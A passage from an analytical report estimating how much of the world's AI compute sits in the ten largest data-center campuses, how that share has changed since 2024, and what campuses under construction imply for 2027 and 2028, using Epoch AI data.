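The statement may not hold for every frontier model. It covers "most" of Anthropic's models, so the largest could be exceptions. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov argued that the company's most capable models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP. The statement also covers only released models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, notes that Anthropic had three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. The November model was clearly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model.

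The third reason is that other developers may need more compute for the same result. Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), though McCandlish acknowledged that the company cannot see competitors' training data. Anthropic has proposed that regulation of large developers' models start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26. A campus of 100,000 H100e could finish a 10^25 FLOP run in about 40 hours.

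### Can only the largest campuses train frontier models?

A training run of 10^26 FLOP clearly doesn't need one of the largest campuses. Training in 16-bit over 100 days, a developer would need about 33,000 H100e. Of the 31 campuses in Epoch AI's table that were running at the end of March 2026, 30 had at least that much. The exception was Google's Pryor (North), which has since become one of the largest.

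Most of those sites are too small for larger runs. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's next big pretraining run, which the company has delayed until January 2027, will take about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 16-bit. Finishing that in 100 days would require about 500,000 H100e. Only New Carlisle had that much at the end of March, and just six known campuses did by late November. A smaller campus could still do the run if the developer waited longer or divided the work among several sites.

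In 2025, Epoch AI projected training runs that would use 2.5 million H100e, which implies an even greater need for large sites. No campus was that big in November 2026, and OpenAI's entire fleet at the end of 2025 was smaller. At 35 percent utilisation, 2.5 million H100e would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 16 hours. A month of training would total about 4.5 × 10^27 FLOP, 45 times the 10^26 FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

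The projection and Anthropic's statement do not strictly contradict each other, because one is about the number of chips and the other about the number of operations. A developer could use a huge campus to finish a modest run in a few days, but would have little reason to build one just for such runs. Experiments and inference better explain much of the capacity at the largest sites, unless developers expect their runs to grow greatly.

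The size of a run also matters for proposals to limit AI development by monitoring large clusters. backslashN called Anthropic's statement bad news for such agreements, because smaller, unmonitored clusters may be enough to train dangerous models. A run of 10^26 FLOP spread over six months takes only about 9,300 H100e in 8-bit, or twice that in 16-bit. Those chips would need 9 to 18 MW at the average ratio of compute to power in Epoch's database, far less than the roughly 100 MW at which Epoch usually starts tracking American campuses. Nesov replied that the effect depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities require, and that a model as capable as Fable 5.2 might need more than 10^26 FLOP even with the latest improvements in training.

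Repeating a known run is also easier than developing a new frontier model, because the developer of a new model must first find out which methods work. This research can take far more compute than the final run. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with 1 million H100e could carry out dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once. Much of the research consists of separate experiments, so a company can spread it over many campuses. Google DeepMind may already do so, since at most 13 percent of its compute is at the ten largest campuses.

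## Has the share been rising?

The ten largest campuses' share of the world's AI compute has probably risen since the end of 2024, but only from about 15 percent to about 18 percent. The share appears to have doubled in Epoch AI's site data, but most of that increase disappears when the 2024 figure includes older data centers missing from the data.

These shares are based on a world total calculated from chip sales, allowing three months for chips to start running. We use this total because it goes back to 2024. It puts the latest share at 18 percent, compared with 20 percent when the share is calculated from the coverage of Epoch's database.

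### How fast has the largest campus grown?

Since August 2024 the record for the largest campus has passed between five companies. The table combines two analyses by Epoch, one of compute and one of power, with its latest estimates for Colossus 2:

| Date | Record holder | Compute record (H100e) | IT power record (MW) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 | 237 |
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | – |
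| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 | 278 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 398 |
| October 2025 | Fairwater Atlanta | 370,000 | – |
| December 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 626 |
| February 2026 | Prometheus | 490,000 | – |
| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 910 |
| May 2026 | Prometheus | 760,000 | – |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 | 946 |
| October 2026 | New Carlisle | – | 1,037 |
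| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 1,246 |

Epoch AI fitted an exponential trend to the compute records up to May 2026 and found that they grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Extending the trend to late November gives about 1.4 million H100e. Colossus 2 has slightly more, so the record has stayed close to the trend.

The largest campus gains share if it grows faster than the world stock:

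yearly change in share = yearly growth of the largest campus ÷ yearly growth of the world stock

The latest growth rate for the stock is 2.6-fold a year:

3.3 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 1.27

At those rates, the largest campus's share rises by about a quarter each year, for example from 3.0 to 3.8 percent. But Epoch has also published a 3.3-fold growth rate for the world's AI compute, and at that rate the share stays flat.

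The 3.3-fold rate for the world is a poor match for this comparison because it includes the 2023 surge in chip sales, which came before any of the records in the table.

A better comparison uses the stock's growth over the same period as the records. Chip makers had sold 6.7 million H100e by the end of 2024. If sales grew steadily that year at the 2.5-fold rate that Epoch AI found for the period since 2024, about 1.7 million of those came in the last quarter and were not yet running. That leaves 5.0 million in operation at the end of 2024. The same method gives about 25 million for the middle of 2026, so the deployed stock grew fivefold in 18 months, or 2.9-fold a year:

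3.3 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 1.14

The largest campus's share would then have risen by about 14 percent a year.

It is uncertain whether the share has been rising or falling, because the 3.3-fold annual growth rate comes from only a handful of records. Epoch tested that rate by randomly changing the compute estimates and dates 1,000 times, each time picking out the records again and refitting the trend. The middle 90 percent of results ran from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. With the stock growing 2.9-fold a year, the largest campus's share could have been falling by a fifth each year or rising by three-quarters.

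The actual shares are more informative than the growth rates alone:

| Date | Largest campus | Compute (H100e) | Deployed world stock (million H100e) | Share (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| End of 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Mid-2025 | New Carlisle | 300,000 | 9.0 | 3.3 |
| End of 2025 | New Carlisle | 470,000 | 16.0 | 2.9 |
| End of March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 | 20.2 | 3.4 |
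| Mid-2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,100,000 | 25 | 4.4 |
| Late November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,475,000 | 39 | 3.8 |

The largest campus's share jumps when a new building opens and then shrinks until the next one does. It nearly doubled between the end of 2024 and late November 2026, but that exaggerates the rise because the period starts just before Colossus 1 doubled in size. Colossus 1 reached 200,000 H100e on 17 February 2025, when the deployed stock was about 5.9 million H100e, giving it a 3.4 percent share. Since then, the largest campus's share has risen by less than half a percentage point.

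### Why does the power record grow more slowly?

The record for IT power has doubled only every ten months, or grown 2.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. Newer chips explain the difference, because they do more arithmetic with each watt:

3.3 ÷ 2.3 ≈ 1.43

Compute per megawatt at the record campuses would therefore have needed to grow about 43 percent a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a similar estimate for the improvement in AI hardware's energy efficiency, roughly 40 percent a year. Colossus 1 had about 720 H100e per megawatt in February 2025, and Colossus 2, which has the same owner, had about 1,175 in June 2026, an improvement of roughly 45 percent a year.

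More efficient chips slow the growth of power both at the largest campus and worldwide, so the slower growth doesn't mean that compute is spreading out. If the world's stock of AI compute grows 2.6-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40 percent, total power grows about 1.9-fold. The largest campus's share of the total still rises, by roughly the same proportion as before.

The power trend's 90 percent interval, 1.9-fold to 2.7-fold a year, is narrower than the compute trend's, but the power trend depends on just six records. In two of those, New Carlisle broke its own previous record. Epoch also simulated errors in the dates and power estimates, which gave a range of 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year. These simulations kept the same six records each time, because reselecting them would favour sites whose power the simulation had happened to raise. The compute simulations did reselect the records,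 which may explain some of their wider range.

### What was the top-ten share at earlier dates?

One campus can set a record while the other nine fall behind, so the table below tracks the top-ten share separately. For each date, it uses each site's latest reading on or before that date in Epoch's June 2026 data. Entries after 11 June, when the data was published, are projections. The corrected figures add older sites and use later estimates where they exist.

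| Date | World stock (million H100e) | Top ten, June data (million H100e) | Share, June data (%) | Top ten, corrected (million H100e) | Share, corrected (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| End of 2024 | 5.0 | 0.43 | 9 | 0.73 | 15 |
| Mid-2025 | 9.0 | 1.36 | 15 | 1.50 | 17 |
| End of 2025 | 16.0 | 2.60 | 16 | 2.61 | 16 |
| End of March 2026 | 20.2 | 3.27 | 16 | 3.27 | 16 |
| Mid-2026 | 25 | 4.96 | 20 | 5.17 | 21 |
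| Late November 2026 | 39 | 7.4 | 19 | 7.1 | 18 |

In the June data, the share rises by about ten percentage points. After the correction, it rises by between three and four points.

The most serious problem is in the first row, where the "top ten" contains only seven sites because no others in the June data had chips running at the end of 2024. The seven were Colossus 1, Papillion, Omaha, New Albany, Council Bluffs (East), DayOne Nusajaya and a STACK Infrastructure site in Virginia.

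The list is short partly because Epoch AI concentrates on newer data centers. The June data also starts in August 2024, so a campus that opened before then can be missing until its next reading. For example, Microsoft's Project Osmium first appears in March 2025 with 150,000 H100e, but Epoch's later power data shows it already had 95 MW in June 2023.

That power data, from September 2026, is a much better guide to 2024. It lists 20 sites running at the end of that year, with a combined 1.9 GW. Globaia's copy of Epoch's data gives 3.0 GW for the next day, but its interpolation inflates that figure. For example, it shows SpaceXAI's small Atlanta cluster with 10,015 H100e on 1 January 2025, seven weeks before the opening date Epoch gives.

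### Adding the missing sites

Four of the sites missing from the June data at the end of 2024 were probably large enough for the top ten. Epoch's power data gives their megawatts. Their compute has to be estimated, and the figures here assume they ran H100s, which need about 1,453 watts of IT power each:

1,000,000 W ÷ 1,453 W ≈ 688 H100e per MW

| Site | IT power at the end of 2024 (MW) | Estimated compute (H100e) |
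|---|---:|---:|
| Meta-QTS Hillsboro 2 | 180 | 124,000 |
| AWS New Albany | 113 | 78,000 |
| Microsoft Project Osmium | 95 | 65,000 |
| QTS Richmond 1 | 94 | 65,000 |

These four sites had about 332,000 H100e between them. The six largest from the June data had 398,000:

(332,000 + 398,000) ÷ 5.0 million ≈ 15 percent

The conversion from power to compute could overestimate the compute, since Project Osmium's 95 MW dates from 2023 and may have powered some older chips. In Epoch's June data, Google's older TPUs at Papillion provide only about 338 H100e per megawatt. At that rate, the four sites would have had about 163,000 H100e, and the top-ten share would have been 11 percent.

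The correction could also be too small. Meta's cluster of 100,000 H100s from late 2024 may already be in the table, because the site in Hillsboro, Oregon had room for about that many. If the cluster was somewhere else, the top-ten share at the end of 2024 was nearly 16 percent. Hillsboro could also have been larger than Colossus 1 then, which would raise the largest campus's share from 2.0 to about 2.5 percent.

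Epoch's older GPU Clusters dataset provides a loose check on the share at the end of 2024. Its running systems totaled about 1.1 million H100e in March 2025, including 100,000 that Colossus 1 had added in February. Without that addition, the total was at most about 1.0 million, or 20 percent of the stock deployed at the end of 2024. The ten largest systems had less than that, because the total was spread over hundreds of systems. The dataset included very few of Google's TPUs, so 20 percent isn't a strict ceiling for the true top ten, but the comparison still makes a share far above 15 percent less likely.

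The missing sites matter much less at later dates. Including QTS Richmond 1, Hillsboro and Google's campus at Bristow, Virginia, would raise the mid-2025 share by less than two points. By the end of 2025, the new campuses were so large that only Richmond 1 would enter the top ten, and it would barely change the total. Epoch AI found a share of 15 percent for 13 campuses in November 2025, so the late-2025 estimate has also been stable as the database has grown.

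The correction for mid-2026 comes mostly from revised dates. Epoch's June data had Google's Pryor campus expanding in May and New Carlisle in June. Later estimates moved those expansions to August and October, which lowers the total, but also moved a large expansion at Colossus 2 from 1 July to 15 June, which raises it. The changes nearly cancel, so the share is about 20 percent under either set of estimates.

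### Checking the rise in megawatts

Power is another way to test the rise, and it doesn't require guessing which chips the older sites had. In Epoch's data, the ten largest campuses had 1.3 GW of IT power at the end of 2024, 3.1 GW a year later and 5.0 GW in mid-2026, a 3.8-fold increase in 18 months.

The world's AI compute grew fivefold in the same 18 months. If efficiency improved by 40 percent a year, the power behind that compute grew about threefold:

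5.0 ÷ 1.4^1.5 ≈ 3.0

The top ten's share of power therefore rose by about a quarter. By late November, the ten largest campuses had between 5.8 and 6.8 GW, and their share of power was 6 to 25 percent higher than at the end of 2024. The corrected share of compute rose by 24 percent, at the upper end of that range.

The two results are not fully independent, because they use the same world total and Epoch often estimates a campus's compute from its power. But the power figures suggest that the assumption about H100s isn't creating the rise.

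### The record since 2019

Data going back to 2019 suggest that the share has risen, but they don't settle the matter. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading systems grew 2.5-fold a year from 2019 to early 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 2.4 to 2.7. Epoch estimates that the installed compute of Nvidia chips has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Dividing the first rate by the second gives a share that rose about 9 percent a year, or about 65 percent over six years.

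Comparing the largest system at each end of the period gives the opposite result. Colossus 1 in March 2025 had more than 50 times the performance of Summit, the largest system in January 2019. If installed Nvidia compute grew 2.3-fold a year, it would have grown about 170-fold over the same period. Summit's share of the world's Nvidia compute would then have been around three times Colossus 1's.

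The results differ because the 2.5-fold growth rate describes all the systems that entered the world's top ten, and Summit was unusually large for its time. The researchers found that several other big machines from 2017 and 2018 were also well above the later trend. Those machines mostly served scientific research, so they are a doubtful starting point for a history of AI campuses. The leading company-owned systems grew 2.7-fold a year, compared with 1.9-fold for the public sector. At the company rate, the share would have risen about 17 percent a year, though this is uncertain because the dataset's coverage is low.

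The power trend since 2019 also fits the recent one. The power needed by leading systems doubled every 13 months and their performance per watt improved by 34 percent a year, so their performance grew about 2.5-fold a year.

### How strong is the evidence for a rise?

The best evidence for a real rise is that compute at the ten largest campuses grew faster than the world stock, even after the correction. It grew almost tenfold between the end of 2024 and late November 2026, while the stock grew just under eightfold. The largest campus stayed on its trend of 3.3-fold growth a year, while growth in the stock slowed from threefold in 2025 to 2.6-fold. The top-twenty share also rose, from 22 percent in March 2026 to about 24 percent in late November, so larger campuses are not simply replacing others near the top of the list.

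The timing is weaker evidence of a lasting trend. The corrected share was flat or falling for nine months, from 17 percent in mid-2025 to 16 percent at the end of March 2026. Almost all of the rise came between April and June 2026, when Fairwater Wisconsin opened and Colossus 2, Abilene, Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta all expanded. The share then fell two or three points by late November. A few large buildings opening in the same quarter could produce this pattern without any lasting trend.

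A small change in dates can shift the share by as much as the whole rise. Epoch dates the first big openings at Amazon's two campuses, New Carlisle and Madison, to 23 June 2025. The corrected top-ten share was about 13 percent on 22 June and 17 percent on 30 June. Starting from 22 June would make the rise to late November one and a half times as large, while starting from 30 June would nearly remove it.

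Unlisted campuses could also explain the difference. To match their late November 2026 share, the top ten would have needed about 905,000 H100e at the end of 2024, or 175,000 more than the corrected estimate. Three missing sites of 110,000 H100e each would be enough. With H100s, each would have needed about 160 MW, less than Hillsboro had. Missing sites of that size would have almost no effect on the share now, because the tenth-largest campus has 293,000 H100e.

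Campus boundaries have a similar effect. The SemiAnalysis ranking described by Data Center Richness groups sites into wider clusters. Under that grouping, Omaha, Papillion and Council Bluffs (East) would have been one campus with 183,000 H100e at the end of 2024, well ahead of Colossus 1. If Google's Columbus and New Albany sites also count as one campus, the top-ten share rises only from about 17 to 19 percent.

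The delay between a chip's sale and its first use may also have changed, as CoreWeave's installation time did during 2025. If chips now started running as soon as makers sold them, the world's deployed stock in late November would have been about 49 million H100e and the top-ten share 14 percent, slightly lower than at the end of 2024. If the delay had instead grown to six months, the share would have been 23 percent. With a six-month delay at both dates, the share would still have risen, from about 20 to 23 percent.

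A rough calculation can combine these errors. The ratio between the two corrected shares is 1.24. Suppose the 2024 top ten could be wrong by 20 percent, the latest top ten by 15 percent and the growth of the world stock by 20 percent:

√(0.20² + 0.15² + 0.20²) ≈ 0.32

e^0.32 ≈ 1.38

Dividing and multiplying 1.24 by 1.38 gives a range of 0.9 to 1.7, so the share could have fallen by a tenth or risen by 70 percent. Most of that range is above 1, but the error sizes are judgments, and unlisted older sites would lower the ratio. The chance that the share has risen at all is perhaps three in four. It is very unlikely to have doubled since the end of 2024, although the uncorrected data suggests it did.

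## What do the campuses under construction imply for 2027 and 2028?

If every campus opens on schedule, the ten largest will have about 18 million H100e in January 2028, two and a half times the top-ten total in late November 2026. That would be 13 percent of the world's deployed AI compute if the world stock grows threefold a year, and 18 percent if it grows 2.5-fold. The top-ten share was about 18 percent in November 2026, so it would stay flat or fall even though the campuses are getting much larger. The January 2028 total could easily be lower, because nearly two-thirds of it is due between mid-September 2027 and New Year's Day 2028, and most large campuses have opened later than projected.

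### How accurate were the projections from 2025?

In November 2025, Epoch AI named five campuses that would probably pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026 and gave a month for each. The table compares those months with Epoch's later estimates. Epoch now lists IT power, so the facility power here assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for Amazon and 1.4 for Colossus 2 and Abilene, in line with Epoch's defaults. Microsoft and Meta lease some of their buildings, so the table gives a range for their campuses, calculated with both PUE values.

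| Campus | Projected month for 1 GW | Later estimate | Delay (months) | Facility power at that point (GW) |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | March 2026 | 2 | 1.09 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | June 2026 | 4 | 1.32 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | March 2026 | Not reached | – | 0.76–0.89 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | January to July 2027 | 8–14 | 1.04 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | November 2026 | 4 | 1.15 |

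All five campuses were late. New Carlisle's two-month delay is within the usual error of Epoch AI's dates, but that error is less likely to explain the other delays. Epoch AI records a campus as reaching 1 GW on the date of its first reading at or above that level, so the campus may have reached it somewhat earlier.

Colossus 2 took between 15 and 16 months to go from clearing land to 1 GW. That was longer than the 12 months xAI had planned, but not slow compared with other campuses in Epoch's 2025 comparison, which needed up to 3.6 years.

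Fairwater Atlanta, which Epoch AI had called a borderline case, fell short because it was smaller than projected. Epoch now estimates that the campus has reached its full planned size, with 636 MW of IT power. Two more buildings are under construction there, but Epoch does not know whether Microsoft will use them.

Prometheus is the furthest behind, partly because Epoch removed six misidentified buildings from its estimate in April 2026.

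Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100e in 2026, close to the 1.475 million it estimated in late November. Its forecast in June 2026, between those two, was too low. It expected the campus to reach 1.1 million in July and listed no further growth.

Epoch had also expected Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin to have 5 million H100e each when complete. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* now projects 4.14 million H100e and 1.6 GW of IT power for January 2028, the month Epoch originally gave for the first phase. Meta claims that Hyperion will eventually have 5 GW of capacity, but Epoch has found no concrete evidence that all of it will be at this site.

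Fairwater Wisconsin's schedule has changed more. Its first building opened in April 2026, only a month later than projected. Epoch AI's *Microsoft’s Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (2025) projected that the campus would reach 3.3 GW by late 2027, when a fourth building would open. Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects that the full campus will reach 4.53 million H100e in May 2028, eight months later than first projected. In January 2028 the campus would have only 889,000 H100e, less than a fifth of what Epoch once expected by then.

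### Why do plans slip or shrink?

Prometheus, where Meta houses many of its chips in weatherproof tents, is the clearest case of a power-supply delay. Five tents looked structurally complete in May 2026, but the gas plant next to them was still under construction. An infrared drone video from 31 August showed heat coming from the roof vents of four tents in a group of six. About 69 percent of the plant's turbine capacity was running, which is consistent with two-thirds of the tents being in use.

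Another 12 tents to the north also looked finished by then but had no power plant to supply them. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* assumes that six of these started running by 30 November, along with the last two tents in the southern group. The other six depend on a third gas plant not due until the third quarter of 2028, so they could stand idle for almost two years.

This delay affects the current ranking too. Epoch raised its estimate for Prometheus from 536,000 to 770,000 H100e, assuming that both gas plants were fully running by the end of November. If they weren't, the top-ten share in late November was about 0.6 percentage points lower.

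Companies often build their own power plants to avoid waiting for a grid connection. At least three of the seven American Stargate sites will use on-site gas, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. But the plants can also cause delays, as at Prometheus.

Permits can affect where a company builds as well as when. Epoch AI thinks SpaceXAI may have put Colossus 2's gas turbines in Mississippi rather than Tennessee to get faster approval. Completion dates in official filings can also be too early. A filing gives 12 September 2026 as the completion date for the first building at Goodnight, a Texas campus that Google probably uses. Epoch AI's *Goodnight* puts the opening in mid-December instead, because builders had only begun installing the cooling in April.

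Goodnight therefore probably had no chips running in late November, although Epoch's June table lists 250,000 H100e there from August. Replacing Goodnight with Google's Omaha campus in the November top twenty lowers the group's total by only about 50,000 H100e.

Companies sometimes pause a later phase while continuing with the first. Microsoft paused construction on parts of its Wisconsin site, according to a local news report linked in Globaia's copy of Epoch's data. In March 2025, a Microsoft spokesperson described the first phase as "fully on track". By May 2026, the company had regraded the northern part of the site for a new nine-building design. The pause may have given Microsoft time to redesign the later phase, but the records don't show whether it caused the change.

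A financing failure is harder for outsiders to document. Epoch lists financing as a challenge for Stargate, a $500 billion project. Hyperion, Cedar Rapids, Goodnight, Stargate UAE and the Abilene expansion would together cost about $206 billion, by Epoch's estimates.

OpenAI and Oracle had planned to use the new buildings in the Abilene expansion, but OpenAI decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* mentions reported interest from Nvidia and Meta before Microsoft took the site. Construction continued for Microsoft, so OpenAI's withdrawal did not reduce the world's future supply of compute.

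Local opposition has stopped some growth in Lordstown, Ohio, which banned future data centers. The Stargate site there is unlikely to exceed 0.3 GW, too little to affect the top ten. A larger Stargate campus in Saline Township, Michigan, also faces local opposition. Epoch expected it to have about 2.9 million H100e by the end of 2028, so canceling it would remove one of the largest planned campuses.

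In October 2026, Epoch AI cut its compute projection for QTS Cedar Rapids but left the planned power unchanged. Epoch had assumed that the whole campus would use Nvidia's Rubin chips, but it now expects the first phase to use B300s, which are older and less efficient.

### The ten largest campuses in January 2028

Epoch's June 2026 table implies a top-ten total of 17.5 million H100e on 1 January 2028. Newer estimates raise it to 18.2 million:

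| Campus | June projection (million H100e) | Latest projection (million H100e) | Last expansion included |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Hyperion | 3.7 | 4.14 | January 2028 |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 | 2.25 | November 2027 |
| Stargate UAE | 2.0 | 2.02 | January 2028 |
| Goodnight | 2.0 | 2.01 | October 2027 |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 | 1.82 | February 2027 |
| Abilene expansion | 1.5 | 1.48 | November 2027 |
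| Google Fort Wayne | 0.18 | 1.40 | August 2027 |
| Stargate Shackelford | 0.31 | 1.07 | November 2027 |
| Abilene | 1.0 | 1.02 | November 2026 |
| Prometheus | 1.0 | 0.99 | July 2027 |

The figures for Fort Wayne, Indiana, and Shackelford County, Texas, come from Globaia's September copy of the data. Both campuses open one building at a time, and Epoch has since worked out separate dates for their buildings. In the June data, Fort Wayne's next big expansion after 2026 was a single step in April 2028.

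Dividing by the world stock requires a guess about its growth. It was 20.2 million H100e at the end of March 2026, 1.75 years before the date of the projection:

20.2 million × 2.5^1.75 ≈ 100 million H100e

20.2 million × 3^1.75 ≈ 138 million H100e

The top-ten share is then:

18.2 million ÷ 100 million ≈ 18 percent

18.2 million ÷ 138 million ≈ 13 percent

At the latest growth rate, 2.6-fold a year, the ten campuses would have 17 percent of the stock. Growth could also be slower than any of these rates, for example if an industry-wide power shortage delayed the use of new chips. If the stock only doubled each year, it would reach 68 million H100e, and the ten campuses would have 27 percent of it if they opened on time. But such a shortage would probably delay some of the campuses too.

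The projected compute depends heavily on Rubin chips. Epoch AI's *QTS Cedar Rapids* puts the first phase at 510,000 H100e from 448 MW, or about 1,140 per megawatt. The second phase, with Rubins, would have about 2,540 per megawatt. Hyperion's projection uses nearly the same ratio as this second phase for the whole campus. If Meta had to fill Hyperion with B300s, its 1,632 MW would provide only about 1.9 million H100e. A shortage of Rubins would also slow the growth of the world stock, so the campuses' share of that stock would fall by less than their compute.

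Stargate UAE, in Abu Dhabi, is the least certain of the four largest campuses. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* relies on an image from November 2025, which showed two partly built data centers and no clear sign of more. Epoch expects those two to provide 200 MW of IT power in December 2026. Its median estimate for reaching the full 1 GW is January 2028, assuming eight more buildings start within a few months of each other.

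Export limits could also hold back the Abu Dhabi campus. Reported agreements suggest that Oracle and G42, the likely owner of the campus's chips, can together buy about 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. At the performance Epoch assumes for Cedar Rapids, the first 200 MW would take about 100,000 B300s and the other 800 MW about 200,000 Rubins, which is about three years' allowance in total. If only the first two buildings were running in January 2028, Fairwater Wisconsin would replace the campus in the top ten, whose total would fall to 17.1 million H100e.

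### Why can campuses grow while their share falls?

Between late November 2026 and January 2028, the combined compute of the ten largest campuses would rise from 7.1 to 18.2 million H100e, or about 2.4-fold a year. If the world stock grows faster than that, their share of it will fall.

If the world's stock of compute grows 2.5-fold a year, it gains about 61 million H100e over those 13 months. The top ten add 11 million, or 18 percent of that, which matches their current share, so their share stays the same. If the stock grows threefold a year, the same 11 million is only 11 percent of the new compute, and their share falls.

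Very large campuses will become more common if current schedules hold. Only Colossus 2 and Abilene had more than a million H100e in late November, but nine campuses would have that much in January 2028. The size of the tenth-largest campus would rise from 293,000 to 989,000 H100e over the same period.

The largest campus's share of the world's compute would stay roughly the same. Hyperion would have between 3 and 4 percent, compared with 3.8 percent for Colossus 2 in late November. Epoch's trend for record-setting campuses, extended to January 2028, gives about 5 million H100e. Hyperion would be somewhat below that but well within the range Epoch considers likely.

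### How much would delays or missing campuses change the result?

A one-year delay at both Hyperion and Cedar Rapids would remove the two largest entries. Fairwater Wisconsin, with 889,000 H100e, and New Carlisle, with 818,000, would replace them:

18.2 million − 6.4 million + 1.7 million ≈ 13.5 million H100e

The share would drop to 13 percent with 2.5-fold growth in the stock, or 10 percent with threefold growth.

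Epoch dates all of Hyperion's compute and most of Stargate UAE's to 1 January 2028, so even a short delay would lower the total for that day. The top-ten total one day earlier would be 13.7 million H100e. The real increase should be more gradual, because Meta and OpenAI will probably start using their buildings one after another. Hyperion's first two buildings already had finished roofs in April 2026.

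The next table also tests a general delay of four months, the same as at Colossus 2 and Abilene.

| Case | Top ten (million H100e) | Share with 2.5-fold growth (%) | Share with threefold growth (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Current schedules | 18.2 | 18 | 13 |
| Hyperion and Cedar Rapids one year late | 13.5 | 13 | 10 |
| All future openings four months late | 9.4 | 9 | 7 |
| Two unlisted campuses of 2 million H100e each | 20.2 | 20 | 15 |
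| Fairwater Wisconsin finished by January 2028 | 21.7 | 22 | 16 |

The four-month case is so severe because most of the new compute is due in late 2027. The case also assumes that chips enter service on time everywhere else. If the rest of the world's chips were also four months late, the share would be 13 or 10 percent instead of 9 or 7.

Recent experience suggests this case is too pessimistic about the total. In late November 2026, the top ten were only about 5 percent below Epoch's June projection, despite delays at several sites, because Colossus 2 and Google's Pryor campus grew more than expected. Similar growth could offset some of the delays in 2027. But five months is a short test, and the January 2028 projection depends much more on campuses that have no chips yet.

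A large campus missing from Epoch's data would raise the share, but a site started in December 2026 would have only 13 months to reach the January 2028 top ten. Colossus 2 took more than 15 months to reach 1 GW. Epoch also reviewed the known projects that could become the world's largest data center and concluded that the record size was unlikely to grow faster than its current trend through 2028.

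The more realistic additions are sites already under construction that have no future capacity listed in Epoch's June table. The Stargate campus in Milam County, Texas, is the most plausible. Regulatory filings indicated that its first building would be delivered by October 2026, and OpenAI announced that Milam and Lordstown could reach a combined 1.5 GW by 2027. Epoch expected Milam to have 2.5 million H100e, but not until late 2028. Finishing it a year early would raise the top-ten share by only one or two percentage points.

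The share is more likely to fall than to rise between November 2026 and January 2028. It would stay at 18 percent only if the world stock grew more slowly than its latest 2.6-fold rate, or if unexpected expansion outweighed the delays.

### What could happen later in 2028?

Several of the biggest openings come after January. Epoch expects New Carlisle to reach 1.75 million H100e in March, Fairwater Wisconsin 4.53 million in May, Fort Wayne 2.9 million in June, and Shackelford 4.6 million in November. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 5.1 million at the end of December, which would make that campus the largest in the world.

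For the New Mexico campus, a stormwater permit lists the end of 2027 for that part of the work. Epoch added a year to be cautious, because no building had a completed roof in June 2026. The campus will run on up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which would be one of the largest systems of its kind.

If the Stargate campuses in Michigan, Wisconsin and Milam County are counted, the ten largest campuses would have about 34 million H100e at the end of 2028. That would be 13 percent of the world stock if the stock kept growing 2.5-fold a year, to about 250 million, or 8 percent if it grew threefold a year, to about 410 million.

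These shares are probably too low, because Epoch lists a campus only once construction has started. Globaia's copy of the data lists 86 sites with a planned total of 64 million H100e by the end of 2028. If the world stock reaches 250 million by then, that total would be about a quarter of it, and much of the compute would have to go to unlisted sites or to further expansions at known campuses. Companies still have time to start some very large campuses, since one that breaks ground in early 2027 could pass 1 GW before the end of 2028 even if it took six months longer than Colossus 2.
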